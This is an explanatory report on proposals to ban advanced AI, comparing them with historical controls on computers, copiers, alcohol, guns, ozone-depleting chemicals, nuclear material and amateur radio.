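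A US bill would pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies would then need permission to develop or distribute models that meet certain technical requirements, and separate approval to put them into use. The department could order a company to modify a dangerous system, disconnect it from the Internet or make it unusable.

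A person who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, even if they did not work for an AI company. The government could confiscate assets and intellectual property connected with a violation. It could also force companies to dissolve, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

The summary does not mention open-weight models, but the bill could affect them severely. As Tom's Guide describes it, the ban covers acquiring and distributing a prohibited system, so it might apply to people who download one as well as those who publish it. The wording on easy modification also creates a problem for publishers. Anyone with the weights can remove a model's safeguards or train it further, so a developer would have to consider what strangers could turn the model into. The department's power to shut systems down would work on a company's own servers, as the June order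 against Anthropic did, but not on copies people had already downloaded.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would prohibit. The press release gives this some support, describing existing AI as able to hack computers and automate AI research, and quoting Casar as saying that the bill would immediately halt AI's ability to develop new AI without humans. Supporters could answer that these abilities are the reason to act now, but the bill would still need a clearer test, because a developer facing 20 years in prison should be able to tell in advance whether a model is legal. The draft treaty's limit on computation is cruder, but developers can calculate before starting whether they would exceed it.

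Blaze Media's *Bern notice* agrees that the dangers should be taken seriously but argues that a department run by a member of the President's cabinet could approve or reject models for political reasons. An independent commission with fixed terms and published criteria would reduce that risk, though it would be slower to change its rules.

A safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), which gives it little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress. The bill is still in committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

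### Banning superintelligence without banning data centres

Sanders had already proposed a different kind of limit. His bill of 25 March, which the U.S. Senate (2026) sent to its commerce committee, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Some people who want superintelligence prohibited oppose domestic bans of this kind. A data centre can run a hospital's software or an existing chatbot without training new models, so a ban on construction would affect many harmless uses. Existing data centres could also still be used to train larger models.

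Scher and colleagues instead propose a draft treaty that would let data centres keep running existing AI and factories keep making chips, although the coalition could limit how many they make. They want chips kept in large, known buildings because inspectors can monitor them there. If only one country stopped construction, companies would have a reason to build where its inspectors had no right to enter.

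## State control of computers and copying machines: North Korea, Romania and the Soviet Union

Scher and colleagues would not regulate home computers, partly because they think monitoring them would be wrong. North Korea lets its citizens own phones, tablets and PCs, but the state decides which programs and files these devices can open, and inspectors check the devices by hand. This is the closest any country has come to a ban on general-purpose computing. Romania and the Soviet Union tried similar controls on typewriters and photocopiers.

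### Phones that delete unapproved files

North Korean smartphones run a modified version of Android, Google's open-source phone system. The first models had few restrictions, and people used them to watch smuggled films. Between 2012 and 2014 the authorities pushed owners to install an update that added a "signature system". *Project Reveal* (Williams and Schiess) examined a later phone and tablet and found that most of the controls still depend on this system.

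North Korea's phone controls rely on the same kind of digital signature as an iPhone or a games console, but they cover documents, photos and music as well as apps. The government signs official apps and content, and each phone signs the photos its owner takes. The phone checks each new file for a valid signature and deletes the file if there isn't one. Phones also delete unapproved files from memory cards, according to 38 North's *The Regime Strikes Back* (2017). A phone's own signature lists the devices that can open the file, so a photo taken on one phone won't open on another unless someone adds the second phone to the signature.

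The phones also record what their owners do. The BBC found that a smuggled phone took a screenshot every five minutes and saved it in a file the owner could see but not open (reported in Fortune, 2025). If the owner typed the Korean name for South Korea, the phone changed it to "puppet state". Williams and Schiess found no evidence that the state was collecting phone data remotely on a large scale. That may have changed. Daily NK, a news site with sources inside the country, obtained an upgraded version of the state's identification app and says it monitors the phone permanently. Owners can't easily do without this app, because payment apps require the number it issues.

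### Red Star

North Korea has its own PC operating system, Red Star. Version 3 leaked in 2014, and the Chaos Communication Congress' *Lifting the Fog on Red Star OS* describes it as a form of Linux that looks like a Mac. Silicon UK's *North Korean OS Tracks Users' Files* reports that it is based on Fedora, a free version of Linux backed by the American company Red Hat.

Red Star secretly marks documents, pictures and videos with a code that identifies the computer. Quartz's *North Korea's dissident-tracking computer software is a dictator's wet dream* explains that the marking happens as soon as someone plugs in a USB stick, and that each new computer adds its own code. Suppose a student copies a South Korean film from a stick to one computer, and a friend then copies it to another. If the police seize the friend's copy, they can use the marks to find both computers. The police can decide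 later whether the film is forbidden, so the software doesn't have to recognise it as forbidden when someone copies it.

Red Star also checks at start-up whether anyone has altered its important files, and it blocks access to some of them even for users with full administrator rights. Nobody outside the country knows how many computers run it. An official program for signing files runs on Windows, so Red Star is not the only system in use.

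North Korea built its controls from open-source software, which gave its engineers a complete operating system that they were free to change. A government that wants locked computers can therefore add a lock to an open-source program and outlaw every other version, without banning open-source software in general.

### Permits, inspectors and penalties

An escapee who reached South Korea in 2017 told Williams and Schiess that he needed stamps from the police and the security agency before he could apply for a phone, and that the process took about three months. A 2017 report said the process had since become faster. A tablet they examined had stickers from two inspections before sale, one by the censors in July 2018 and one by the radio regulator five weeks later.

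After devices are sold, a North Korean unit called Group 109 inspects them for forbidden material. Kretchun, Lee and Tuohy (2017) describe a second unit, Group 118, and the bribery that has developed around media control. Bribes let some owners escape punishment but also give inspectors a reason to keep searching.

A North Korean law passed in 2020 allows the death penalty for smuggling or distributing South Korean media or organising group viewings. In 2025 the UN human rights office, which had interviewed more than 300 escapees, reported that people had been executed for such offences. Installing a "phone manipulation program" carries a sentence of labour. Williams and Schiess give the term as at least three months in one place and up to three months in another. Having a phone without the state's blocking software brings a fine of 50,000 to 100,000 won, a fifth to two-fifths of the price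 of a 43-inch television that state TV showed on sale in 2020. Companies that fail to control their networks face fines of up to 1.5 million won.

The government also removes features until it can control them. In 2014 North Koreans were apparently using a foreign embassy's open Wi-Fi to reach the Internet. The authorities ordered embassies to shut down their Wi-Fi until inspectors had approved it, and Wi-Fi soon stopped working on North Korean phones. Wi-Fi returned in 2018 on one state network in central Pyongyang that requires an approved device, a special SIM card and a password.

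### How much foreign media still circulates

In 2024 South Korea's Unification Ministry published a survey of 6,351 escapees. About 83 percent of those who had left between 2016 and 2020 said they had watched foreign videos in the North. That figure may overstate viewing across the country, because most escapees come from provinces near the Chinese border, where smuggled goods are easiest to get, and people who enjoy South Korean dramas may be more likely to leave. Nearly all the respondents also left before the 2020 law. Recent evidence is scarce because North Korea sealed its border during the pandemic, and fewer than 70 escapees reached the South in each of 2021 and 2022.

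Williams and Slavney (2024) tried to fill this gap for the Stimson Center's *Digital Surveillance in North Korea* by surveying 100 people still living in the country and interviewing 40 escapees. Even a random sample of 100 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and nobody can draw a random sample in North Korea. People living under such severe laws may also be afraid to admit what they watch.

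North Korea's phone controls seem to work better than its wider ban on foreign media. Williams and Schiess call the signature system relatively successful. People watch much of the smuggled video on other equipment, such as cheap Chinese media players that don't check signatures. Some phone owners have bypassed the checks, and engineers have closed those gaps in later models. One escapee guessed that fewer than 10 percent of people had tried to bypass them, and another that about 30 percent of the university students he knew had done so.

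The government trained some of these people. It sends programmers to work in China and encourages them to bring back hard drives of Internet material for state databases. Some programmers keep forbidden programs for themselves. The state can't easily do without these trips, because its institutions need the information that it keeps from everyone else.

### Romania's typewriters

A Romanian decree that took effect on 28 April 1983 required citizens to register their typewriters with the police and provide a sample of each machine's type. Typewriter letters wear unevenly and sit slightly out of line, so an examiner could compare a leaflet with the samples and perhaps identify the machine. The police could refuse permission to anyone they considered a danger to public order. Time's *The Last Page in the Typewriter* reported that the stated aim was to stop people typing anti-Communist leaflets.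 Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty's *Situation Report* (1983) also covered the rules.

According to a period account quoted by the blog Far Outliers (2022), typewriter owners in Romania had to bring their machines in every year to show that nobody had tampered with the keys, and almost every business had a secret-police officer with a permanent desk. The Romanian Cultural Institute describes at least one agent in every factory, school and large shop, who encouraged and rewarded informing. Typewriter registration was therefore a small addition to an existing surveillance system. A country without such a system would have to build one first, or rely on owners to come forward.

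Punishment could be severe. In 1983 a court sentenced Radu Filipescu, a Bucharest engineer, to ten years in prison for distributing leaflets against the dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, and he served about three years.

Underground publishing, or samizdat, was weaker in Romania than in other communist countries. Radio Romania International attributes this mainly to the brutality of the political police and mentions typewriter registration as one of their methods, so it is hard to tell how much the registration decree achieved by itself. The decree did not cover video recorders, and Western films spread widely on smuggled cassettes. According to The New Republic, one woman, Irina Margareta Nistor, dubbed more than 3,000 films between 1985 and the fall of Ceaușescu in 1989.

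### Soviet photocopiers

The Soviet state mainly kept copiers out of private hands and guarded the ones in offices. According to a second-hand account reposted by the site p4photel, Vladimir Fridkin, who invented the first Soviet copier, let colleagues at his institute use it to copy foreign journals. After two years, the account continues, a KGB officer had it smashed because visitors might copy forbidden material. The later rules reflect the same fear.

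Soviet workplaces had a "First Department", which guarded secrets and reported to the KGB. Anyone who wanted to copy a document had to fill in forms to show that it contained nothing secret. Before national holidays, staff covered and sealed the copier, then checked the seal when they came back. *Soviet state security and the regime of secrecy* (Lezina, 2020) describes a "double presence" of the secret police in industrial enterprises, and notes that security agencies also issued the clearances on which many careers depended. An employee who broke the rules could lose a career without going to court. Anti-Soviet propaganda carried a sentence of up to seven years in prison for a first offence.

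People found ways around the controls on copiers. In 1987 an American reporter working at the newspaper Moscow News found six copiers in a back office, with clerks to operate them. The Christian Science Monitor's *Xerox, KGB, and other tidbits* recounts that she needed a signature for each copy, but several times got around the rule with a smile. Other staff got into the locked office after hours. Samizdat authors didn't need a copier, since a typist with carbon paper could make several copies at once. When desktop computers arrived, First Departments kept sealing the printers but initially ignored the computers, because computers used no paper.

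The controls faded in the late 1980s. Even then, *Proscribed Areas of Cooperative Activity*, from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, lists the manufacture of copying equipment among the restrictions on cooperatives, the small private businesses that Mikhail Gorbachev had allowed. The Los Angeles Times' *Moscow Print Shop Is Latest Beneficiary of Soviet Glasnost* reported that an American chain opened a print shop in Moscow in March 1989 where customers needed no Communist Party permission or censor's stamp. Most had to pay in dollars or other foreign currency. In Hungary, which was less strict, the public could use fewer than a dozen copiers in the early 1980s, all in national libraries, according to the magazine HVG.

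### What the controls cost

Nobody seems to have measured how much work the Soviet Union lost by restricting copiers. The best figures concern official secrecy as a whole. In *Costing secrecy*, Harrison (2015) found that about 34 percent of the surviving management files of the KGB in Soviet Lithuania from 1954 to 1982 existed only to keep track of other secret files. The American departments that spend most on protecting secrets spent 3.1 percent of their direct costs on it in 2010. The comparison is rough, because one figure counts files and the other counts money, and the KGB was probably more secretive than most Soviet organizations. But the gap is so large that Soviet secrecy very likely used a larger share of resources. In his later book, *Secret Leviathan*, Harrison argues that beyond a certain point secrecy made the Soviet state less capable.

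Secrecy rules took up staff time. In 1969, for example, Soviet engineers returned from a machine-tool exhibition in Paris and wrote a 350-page report, which the ordinary typists typed. A new order had made all reports on foreign visits secret, so the First Department told the engineers to write the whole report out again by hand for typists cleared for secret work to retype. It dropped the demand only when the head of the organisation intervened.

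Rules can also be too strict for anyone to obey. A 1947 Soviet law threatened labour-camp commanders with long prison terms if they disclosed where their camps were, but they couldn't order food without telling the supplier the location. They broke the law and spent years asking Moscow for a solution, but no official would approve one.

The CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* reported that Western experts put Soviet information technology five to ten years or more behind the West. Copier controls can explain at most part of this gap, since the Soviet Union also had weak electronics factories and faced Western export controls. The effect of North Korea's controls is even harder to judge, because poverty and sanctions also hold back its economy. Its businesses have plainly lost useful tools, though. They went without Wi-Fi for four years, and almost no one in the country has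 Internet access.

### Would it work in a commercial country?

These governments kept strict control in countries where few people owned computers or copying machines (most North Koreans still don't own a PC), the state controlled imports, and police could search a home or office without a warrant.

The lock would transfer most easily. North Korea added its signature system to phones that people already owned, which suggests that devices already in use are less of an obstacle than they look if one authority controls the updates. Apple, Google and Microsoft already send updates to billions of devices, so a government that could compel these companies could lock many of those devices fairly quickly. PC owners could refuse the update or install a different system, and the government would then have to find them.

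Checking every file would be much harder. If 100 million office workers each received 20 new files a day, there would be two billion files to check daily. Software could sign them all automatically, but then nobody would have reviewed them. With human review, a company might wait days to open a customer's spreadsheet.

A rich country could afford to inspect every phone and computer once a year, but the inspections would achieve little. If a large country had 600 million of these devices and checked each one for 20 minutes a year, the work would take 200 million hours, or about 120,000 inspectors working 1,700 hours each. Romania could check a typewriter once a year because its type changed slowly, but a computer's owner can delete a forbidden program before an inspection and reinstall it that evening. Inspectors would also see only the devices that people brought in.

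To find the rest, police would need to search homes, offices and bags without much reason to suspect anyone in particular. American police generally need a warrant to search even the phone of someone they have arrested, as the Supreme Court ruled in *Riley v. California* (2014). They could enforce a ban against people who sell or advertise forbidden machines, but would rarely discover a machine that someone quietly kept at home.

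A richer state could rely more on remote monitoring. Williams told The Washington Times (2024) that North Korea's digital surveillance is "nowhere near" China's because North Korea lacks the money to upgrade. But China has had trouble imposing controls on PCs. In 2009 it ordered manufacturers to supply filtering software called Green Dam with every new PC. Computer companies, foreign governments and Chinese users objected, and researchers found serious security flaws in the software. The government postponed the rule the day before it was due to start, and later said that only places such as schools and Internet cafés had to use Green Dam.

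In 2017 the Chinese authorities in part of Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, told residents to install an app that searched their phones for forbidden files, and police stopped people in the street to check that they had it. China was already detaining Uyghurs and other Muslims in the region in large numbers.

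## Bans on other technologies and what they achieved

Democracies have also banned things that many people owned or wanted, and researchers have measured the results of those bans much better than North Korea's. How well a ban holds seems to depend mainly on whether people have a lawful substitute, how many producers there are, how much of the banned thing people already have, and how easily inspectors can find it.

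### American Prohibition

From January 1920 to December 1933, the United States banned making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks. People could still legally drink alcohol and keep what they had stored at home before the ban. Doctors could prescribe whisky and churches could use wine, but most drinkers had no lawful substitute. Closing the breweries and distilleries did not end production, because anyone with sugar, yeast and a bucket could make alcohol. The federal government began with about 1,500 agents, or one for every 70,000 Americans. New York repealed its own enforcement law in 1923, which left most enforcement there to federal agents.

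Nobody kept sales figures for illegal drink, so Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated consumption from deaths from cirrhosis and alcoholism, admissions to mental hospitals for alcohol-related psychosis, and arrests for drunkenness. They used years with reliable sales data to work out how each figure usually relates to consumption, then used that relationship to estimate consumption in years without such data. For example, suppose a country has 7 alcohol deaths per 100,000 people when the average adult drinks 5 litres of pure alcohol a year, and 12 when the average is 10 litres. Each extra litre goes with one extra death per 100,000, so a year with 8 deaths per 100,000 suggests an average of 6 litres.

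By one estimate, alcohol consumption fell to about 30 percent of its earlier level when Prohibition began, then rose to 60 or 70 percent within several years. Consumption just after repeal was about the same as in the last years of the ban, and it took roughly another decade to return to its old level.

Each of these measures has faults. Cirrhosis takes years to develop, police can change how readily they arrest drunks, and some bootleg drink contained poisonous industrial alcohol that killed people who had drunk little. Using several measures makes the result less dependent on any one.

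It is harder to say how much of the fall the ban caused. Cirrhosis deaths were already declining before 1920, and *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) estimates that national Prohibition reduced these deaths by only 10 to 20 percent. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) concludes that the ban had a modest effect on drinking and might even have increased it. One of Miron's explanations is that prices did not rise much, because bootleggers paid no taxes and ignored regulations.

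Prices cited by the libertarian Cato Institute are hard to reconcile with that explanation. The price of beer rose by more than 700 percent and that of spirits by 270 percent, according to figures that the economist Irving Fisher had used to argue that Prohibition was working. Bootleggers favoured spirits because a bottle of whisky holds far more alcohol than a bottle of beer, so each drink is easier to hide. This would explain why spirits rose less in price. A ban on AI models could likewise favour small ones that fit on a laptop.

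### The Australian gun buyback

In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Within two weeks, all of Australia's governments had agreed to ban self-loading rifles, self-loading shotguns and pump-action shotguns, and to pay owners for them. Most owners could switch to slower-firing guns that remained legal, and some farmers could get exemptions.

Nearly all guns in Australia were imported. The country's only manufacturer made about 110,000 guns between 1988 and 1996, mostly for the military, and sold 159 to individual Australians. New supply was therefore easy to cut off, and the main problem was the guns people already had.

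Australian owners surrendered about 640,000 guns in a year and received about A$304 million, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *The Gun Buy-Back Scheme* (1997). Running the scheme cost the states and territories about another A$57 million. The government funded it with a one-off income levy, which cost the average taxpayer A$15. The scheme also brought in weapons nobody had planned for, including 22 aircraft cannon that were already illegal, for which the Northern Territory paid A$460,000.

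*Australia* (Reuter and Mouzos, 2003) estimates that Australia's gun buyback removed about a fifth of all the guns in the country. Nobody knew how many guns of the banned types there were, so estimates of the share surrendered range from 40 to 80 percent, which implies that Australians had owned between 0.8 and 1.6 million of them. Police in Tasmania thought owners there had handed in 90 percent, but the figure may have been only 50 percent in New South Wales and Queensland, where the gun lobby was stronger. Victoria already had a register, and owners there surrendered about 70 percent of the banned guns on it, but a fifth of the guns they handed in had never been registered.

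Money and public support probably did more than fear of punishment to make people comply. Possessing a banned gun could bring up to 14 years in prison in New South Wales, but courts there were lenient about gun offences. Of 284 people convicted of the lesser offence of possessing a gun without a licence, 11 went to prison.

Researchers still disagree about how many lives Australia's gun ban saved. Alpers and Ghazarian (2019), in *The ‘perfect storm’ of gun control*, count 14 mass shootings in the 15 years before the ban and no public ones in the 20 years after. At the earlier rate, there would have been about 19. Gun suicides and homicides also fell, but they had already been falling for years. Simon Chapman and colleagues found in 2016 that suicides and homicides without guns declined even faster after the ban, so they could not attribute the drop in gun deaths to the law.

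Other methods give conflicting answers. *The Australian firearms buyback and its effect on gun deaths* looked for sudden breaks in the trend and found no large effect on gun homicide or gun suicide. *The Effect of the Australian National Firearms Agreement on Suicide and Homicide* (2018) found no additional effect on women's gun suicides. The review *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* describes a study that compared Australia with a weighted mix of other countries, chosen from 28. The study found fewer homicides after the buyback but no significant change in suicides. Ramchand and Saunders, in *The Effects of the 1996 National Firearms Agreement in Australia*, judge the evidence strongest for a reduction in gun suicides, mass shootings and killings of women. The evidence for fewer mass shootings is fairly good, but it is weaker for fewer everyday gun deaths, partly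 because, as Reuter and Mouzos point out, criminals had seldom used the banned types.

The number of guns Australians owned later climbed back above its level at the time of the 1996 buyback, reaching a record 4.1 million in 2025, according to Outlook India's *Australian PM Albanese Announces November Start For Major Gun Buyback Scheme* (2026). In December 2025 two gunmen killed 15 people at Bondi Beach in Sydney with legally obtained weapons. One was a straight-pull rifle, which reloads faster than an ordinary bolt-action rifle but is not self-loading, so the 1996 ban did not cover it. Nvidia exploited the same kind of gap in a definition with its special chips for China.

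New South Wales has since put straight-pull guns in a more restricted category and limited most people to four guns. In August 2026 its premier said that owners might return hundreds of thousands of guns, according to The Straits Times' *Australia’s New South Wales to start gun buyback spurred by Bondi attack* (2026). Owners surrendered 1,949 in the first month and applied to hand in another 8,946, according to Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026). It is too early to call the scheme a failure, since a second phase with much higher payments begins in 2027. But only one other jurisdiction, the Australian Capital Territory, has joined the national plan, whereas all eight states and territories took part in 1996.

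### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol controls about 100 chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Every country has joined, and they have phased out nearly 99 percent of the banned chemicals, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

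Few chemical companies made CFCs. The largest, DuPont, produced about a quarter of the world's supply and could profit from selling replacements. The treaty banned members from trading CFCs with countries that stayed out, and later from importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Staying out therefore meant losing suppliers and customers. Poorer countries got later deadlines and financial help. VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam’s emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026) reports that governments recently agreed to provide another $695 million for 2027 to 2029.

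The Montreal Protocol restricted the production and trade of CFCs but let people keep refrigerators that already contained them. Governments didn't have to inspect homes, because old refrigerators eventually wore out and new ones used other refrigerants.

The hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) used as replacements do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to phase them down too. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the phase-down will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. World production of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to the UN Environment Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

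In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, although countries claimed to make almost none. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan had recorded growing spikes when polluted air blew over them, and researchers used atmospheric models to trace the gas to eastern China. The region had released about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. According to Nature Asia's summary, the researchers concluded that the gas came mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, and probably from new, unreported production.

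China accounted for 40 to 60 percent of the global increase in emissions of the banned chemical, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. Researchers could not locate the source of the rest, partly because the monitoring network had gaps. The Chinese authorities closed some illegal plants, according to The Conversation (2019), and global emissions had dropped sharply by 2019. Illegal production lasted for years, but the emissions made it detectable.

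The Montreal Protocol's ban on ozone-destroying chemicals exempts their use as raw material for other products. Negotiators expected this use to decline and only 0.5 percent of the material to escape. But use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 percent escapes. A study cited by Down To Earth estimates that these leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery by about seven years.

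### Nuclear safeguards

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, every member except five recognised nuclear powers promises not to build nuclear weapons. Members may still run reactors, and many rely on a nuclear-armed ally for defence, so they give up less than they would under a complete ban on nuclear technology. Four companies enrich nearly all the uranium for the world's power stations.

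Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nobody diverts material from reactors and fuel plants to bombs. They do this partly by bookkeeping:

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40, ships 30 and ends with 107, 3 kilograms are missing. Inspectors have to judge whether measurement errors could explain the gap.

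In a very large reprocessing plant, measurement errors could often hide the theft of enough plutonium for a bomb. A plant that processes 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, with 1 percent plutonium, handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium. An error of 1 percent is 80 kilograms, ten times the amount that inspectors treat as enough for a bomb. In 2003 Japanese officials said that the measured plutonium at a plant in Tokai had fallen 206 kilograms short of the expected amount over about 25 years. They blamed overestimates and losses in waste, and there was no sign of theft. Inspectors cannot rule out theft from the accounts alone, so they also use cameras, seals and visits at short notice.

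A secret site does not appear in the records that inspectors check. The IAEA inspected Iraq in the 1980s, but Iraq ran a hidden weapons programme that was discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Since 1997 the agency has asked countries to accept a stricter agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and collect dust to test for traces of nuclear work.

A country can continue a nuclear weapons program after inspectors detect it. In 1992, inspectors' samples showed that North Korea had probably separated more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. Military attacks can also reduce what inspectors know. For months after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the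 IAEA could not verify the whereabouts of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. Alliances, American pressure and the cost of a bomb partly explain why there are so few, and nobody knows how much the inspections contributed. The system did not stop every country from getting a bomb, but it probably gave many governments enough confidence in their neighbours to do without one.

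### Technologies that people gave up

These four bans are a poor sample because they are well known. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, has collected many lesser-known cases in which people delayed or dropped a technology that had seemed inevitable. Governments began or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological "death dust", even though an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed. Maas argues that people underestimate how often restraint works because an unbuilt weapon leaves only a few archived papers, which are easier to overlook than the arsenal that remains after an arms treaty fails.

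His list cannot give a success rate, because nobody has a matching count of the technologies that governments tried and failed to stop. Many of his cases were also not bans. Nuclear-powered aircraft were abandoned because they were dangerous and expensive, and France's hovertrain was cancelled because of officials' conflicts of interest. A government can also cancel its own project more easily than it can stop its citizens' projects. Some abandoned ideas are later revived. The United States dropped the nuclear-powered cruise missile in the 1960s, but Russia said in October 2025 that it had tested one.

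Legal uncertainty can deter lawful business. In one of Maas's cases, investors in England neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

Maas does not claim that this history makes restraint on AI likely. Projects were easier to stop when they took many years to produce a return, belonged to one institution or repelled the public. AI companies can sell each new model while they work on the next, and many of them are competing.

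### Computers, AI chips and published software

The two bans that held best, on ozone-destroying chemicals and bomb material, both involved few producers and left people another way to get most of what they needed, though four bans are too few to prove a general rule. The table compares all four with the three things that a computing ban might cover.

| | Lawful substitute | Producers | What people already have | What inspectors can find |
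|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | None for most drinkers | Anyone with sugar and yeast | Private stocks that soon run out | Breweries and bars, but few home stills |
| Rapid-fire guns | Slower guns | Foreign makers, almost none at home | 0.8 to 1.6 million | Imports and registered guns |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | Other chemicals | Few companies | Machines that wear out | Gas in the air |
| Bomb material | Reactors for power, allies for defence | Few plants | Stocks mostly at known sites | Large plants, radiation and dust |
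| Ordinary computers | None | Few makers of advanced chips, many assemblers | More than a billion | Shops and factories, but not homes |
| AI data-centre chips | Slower chips for some work | Very few | The equivalent of about 15 million H100s at the end of 2025 | Large buildings and electricity use |
| Published software | Sometimes another program | Any programmer, and anyone can copy | An unknown number of copies | Public downloads, but not private copies |

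Ordinary computers most resemble Australia's guns. Both last for years, law-abiding people keep them at home, and a government could cut off the supply of new computers and pay owners to hand in old ones. But a billion or more devices run Windows, and if 80 percent of them were handed in, the top of the Australian range, about 200 million would remain.

The comparison with Australia's gun ban fails because no other machine does the work of a general-purpose computer, whereas a farmer who gave up a self-loading rifle could buy a slower one. A government could allow separate devices for writing, accounts and other known tasks, but these could not run programs invented later. Computer owners would therefore have much stronger reasons to disobey than Australian gun owners had, and would behave more like American drinkers during Prohibition. Unlike the drinkers, who could make alcohol at home,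 they could not make modern processors, so the number of computers would slowly fall as machines broke.

AI data-centre chips most resemble nuclear bomb material, because a few factories make them and the largest users keep them in big, visible buildings. Chips are easier to count than plutonium, because an inspector who finds 999 of 1,000 chips knows that one is missing, whereas plutonium measurements have some error. But physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium for a bomb, while the number of chips needed to train a given model keeps falling. Chips also emit no radiation that would help inspectors detect them, and inspectors can't tell what a chip is computing by looking at it. The incentives also differ from those in the CFC ban, because DuPont could sell replacements for CFCs, and Nvidia has nothing comparable to sell in place of its best chips.

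Published software most resembles alcohol under Prohibition. Anyone with the skill can make it at home, many people want it, and established companies would obey a ban long before private users did. But bootleggers had to buy ingredients, run a still and deliver every bottle. Each step cost money and risked arrest, and customers needed more once they had drunk what they bought. A program costs almost nothing to copy and isn't used up, so enforcement can't drive up its price as it did with beer. Monitoring stations also can't detect private copies as they did CFC-11 emissions. A ban would mainly make it riskier to publish and maintain the program. The largest AI models are a partial exception, because few people own the chips to run them.

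## What governments may order in an emergency, and what they have ordered

The United States has twice shut down amateur radio within about a day of entering a war, whereas Prohibition and the Montreal Protocol took years to agree. Amateurs built their own sets and used them at home to exchange messages, at first in Morse code.

### The closures of amateur radio

On 6 April 1917, the day the United States declared war on Germany, President Wilson told the Navy to take over the radio stations it needed and allowed it to close the rest. His order, *Executive Order No. 2585* (Office of the Historian, 1917), relied on a 1912 radio law, so he did not have to wait for Congress to pass a new one.

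The 1917 ban on amateur radio covered receiving as well as transmitting, and amateurs had to take down their antennas, according to *Amateur Radio Shut Down, 1917* (2017). *Centennial of Amateur Radio Blackout for World War I*, from the amateurs' national association, ARRL, adds that private citizens could not own a working set. The Navy also banned experiments with transmitters that sent no signal into the air. *QST*, the association's magazine, complained that "All we can do is to read radio books and think radio thoughts," according to *Shut Down and Called Up*.

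Many amateurs helped enforce the ban. In Baltimore, members of the radio club helped close and seal more than 235 stations, some while the owners were out. In Buffalo, the sheriff and police had closed more than 300 by mid-April. Enforcement was uneven, and the Baltimore club claimed that nobody had yet closed any stations in Washington. These were large numbers for a small hobby. The whole country had only 5,719 licensed amateurs in 1920, after the ban had ended, according to *The Wayback Machine*.

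To catch people who kept transmitting, the Navy used direction finders, which show the direction a signal comes from. *Guarding the Ether During the War* (Boucheron, 1919) describes how operators at three places each drew a line on a map towards the signal. The transmitter was near the point where the lines crossed. At a distance of 60 miles, an error of one degree moves a line by about a mile, which is roughly the accuracy Boucheron reports. Investigators then drove to the area, looked for suspicious wires and confiscated the equipment. Some amateurs had used clothes lines and chicken netting as antennas.

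Receivers were much harder to find, because they gave investigators no signal to follow. Two engineers in the Bronx ran a fine wire around the top of two apartment blocks and listened to stations in France, Germany and Italy. The authorities found out only because an electrician repairing the doorbells happened to touch the wire.

Transmitting became legal again in November 1919, a year after the fighting stopped, and only after a resolution in Congress demanded that the Navy lift the ban.

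The second closure affected many more people. The United States had about 55,000 licensed radio amateurs in June 1940, when the government banned them from contacting foreign stations, according to the FCC's *Foreign Amateur Communication Banned* (1940). On 8 December 1941, the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the FCC suspended all amateur operation. According to QST's *War Comes!* (1942), a mayor or governor could ask for named amateurs to return to the air for civil defence, and monitoring stations received daily lists of those with permission.

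A new Radio Intelligence Division searched for illegal stations. *Time* reported during the war that it had found and closed 361 of them since July 1940. That is less than one percent of the number of licensed amateurs, and it includes illegal stations of every kind. The FCC also registered medical heating machines and other unlicensed equipment that could emit radio signals, according to a wartime government manual, ibiblio's *Federal Communications Commission*.

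Listening remained legal this time. In 1917 few people outside the hobby had a receiver, but by 1940 more than four in five American homes had one, and the government used broadcasts to reach them.

Amateur radio operators got their first band of frequencies back on 21 August 1945, less than a week after Japan announced its surrender. The FCC's *Report of the Federal Communications Commission* (1946) shows that most of the others followed between November 1945 and July 1946, as the armed forces stopped using them. The FCC also cancelled its wartime rules on registering unused transmitters.

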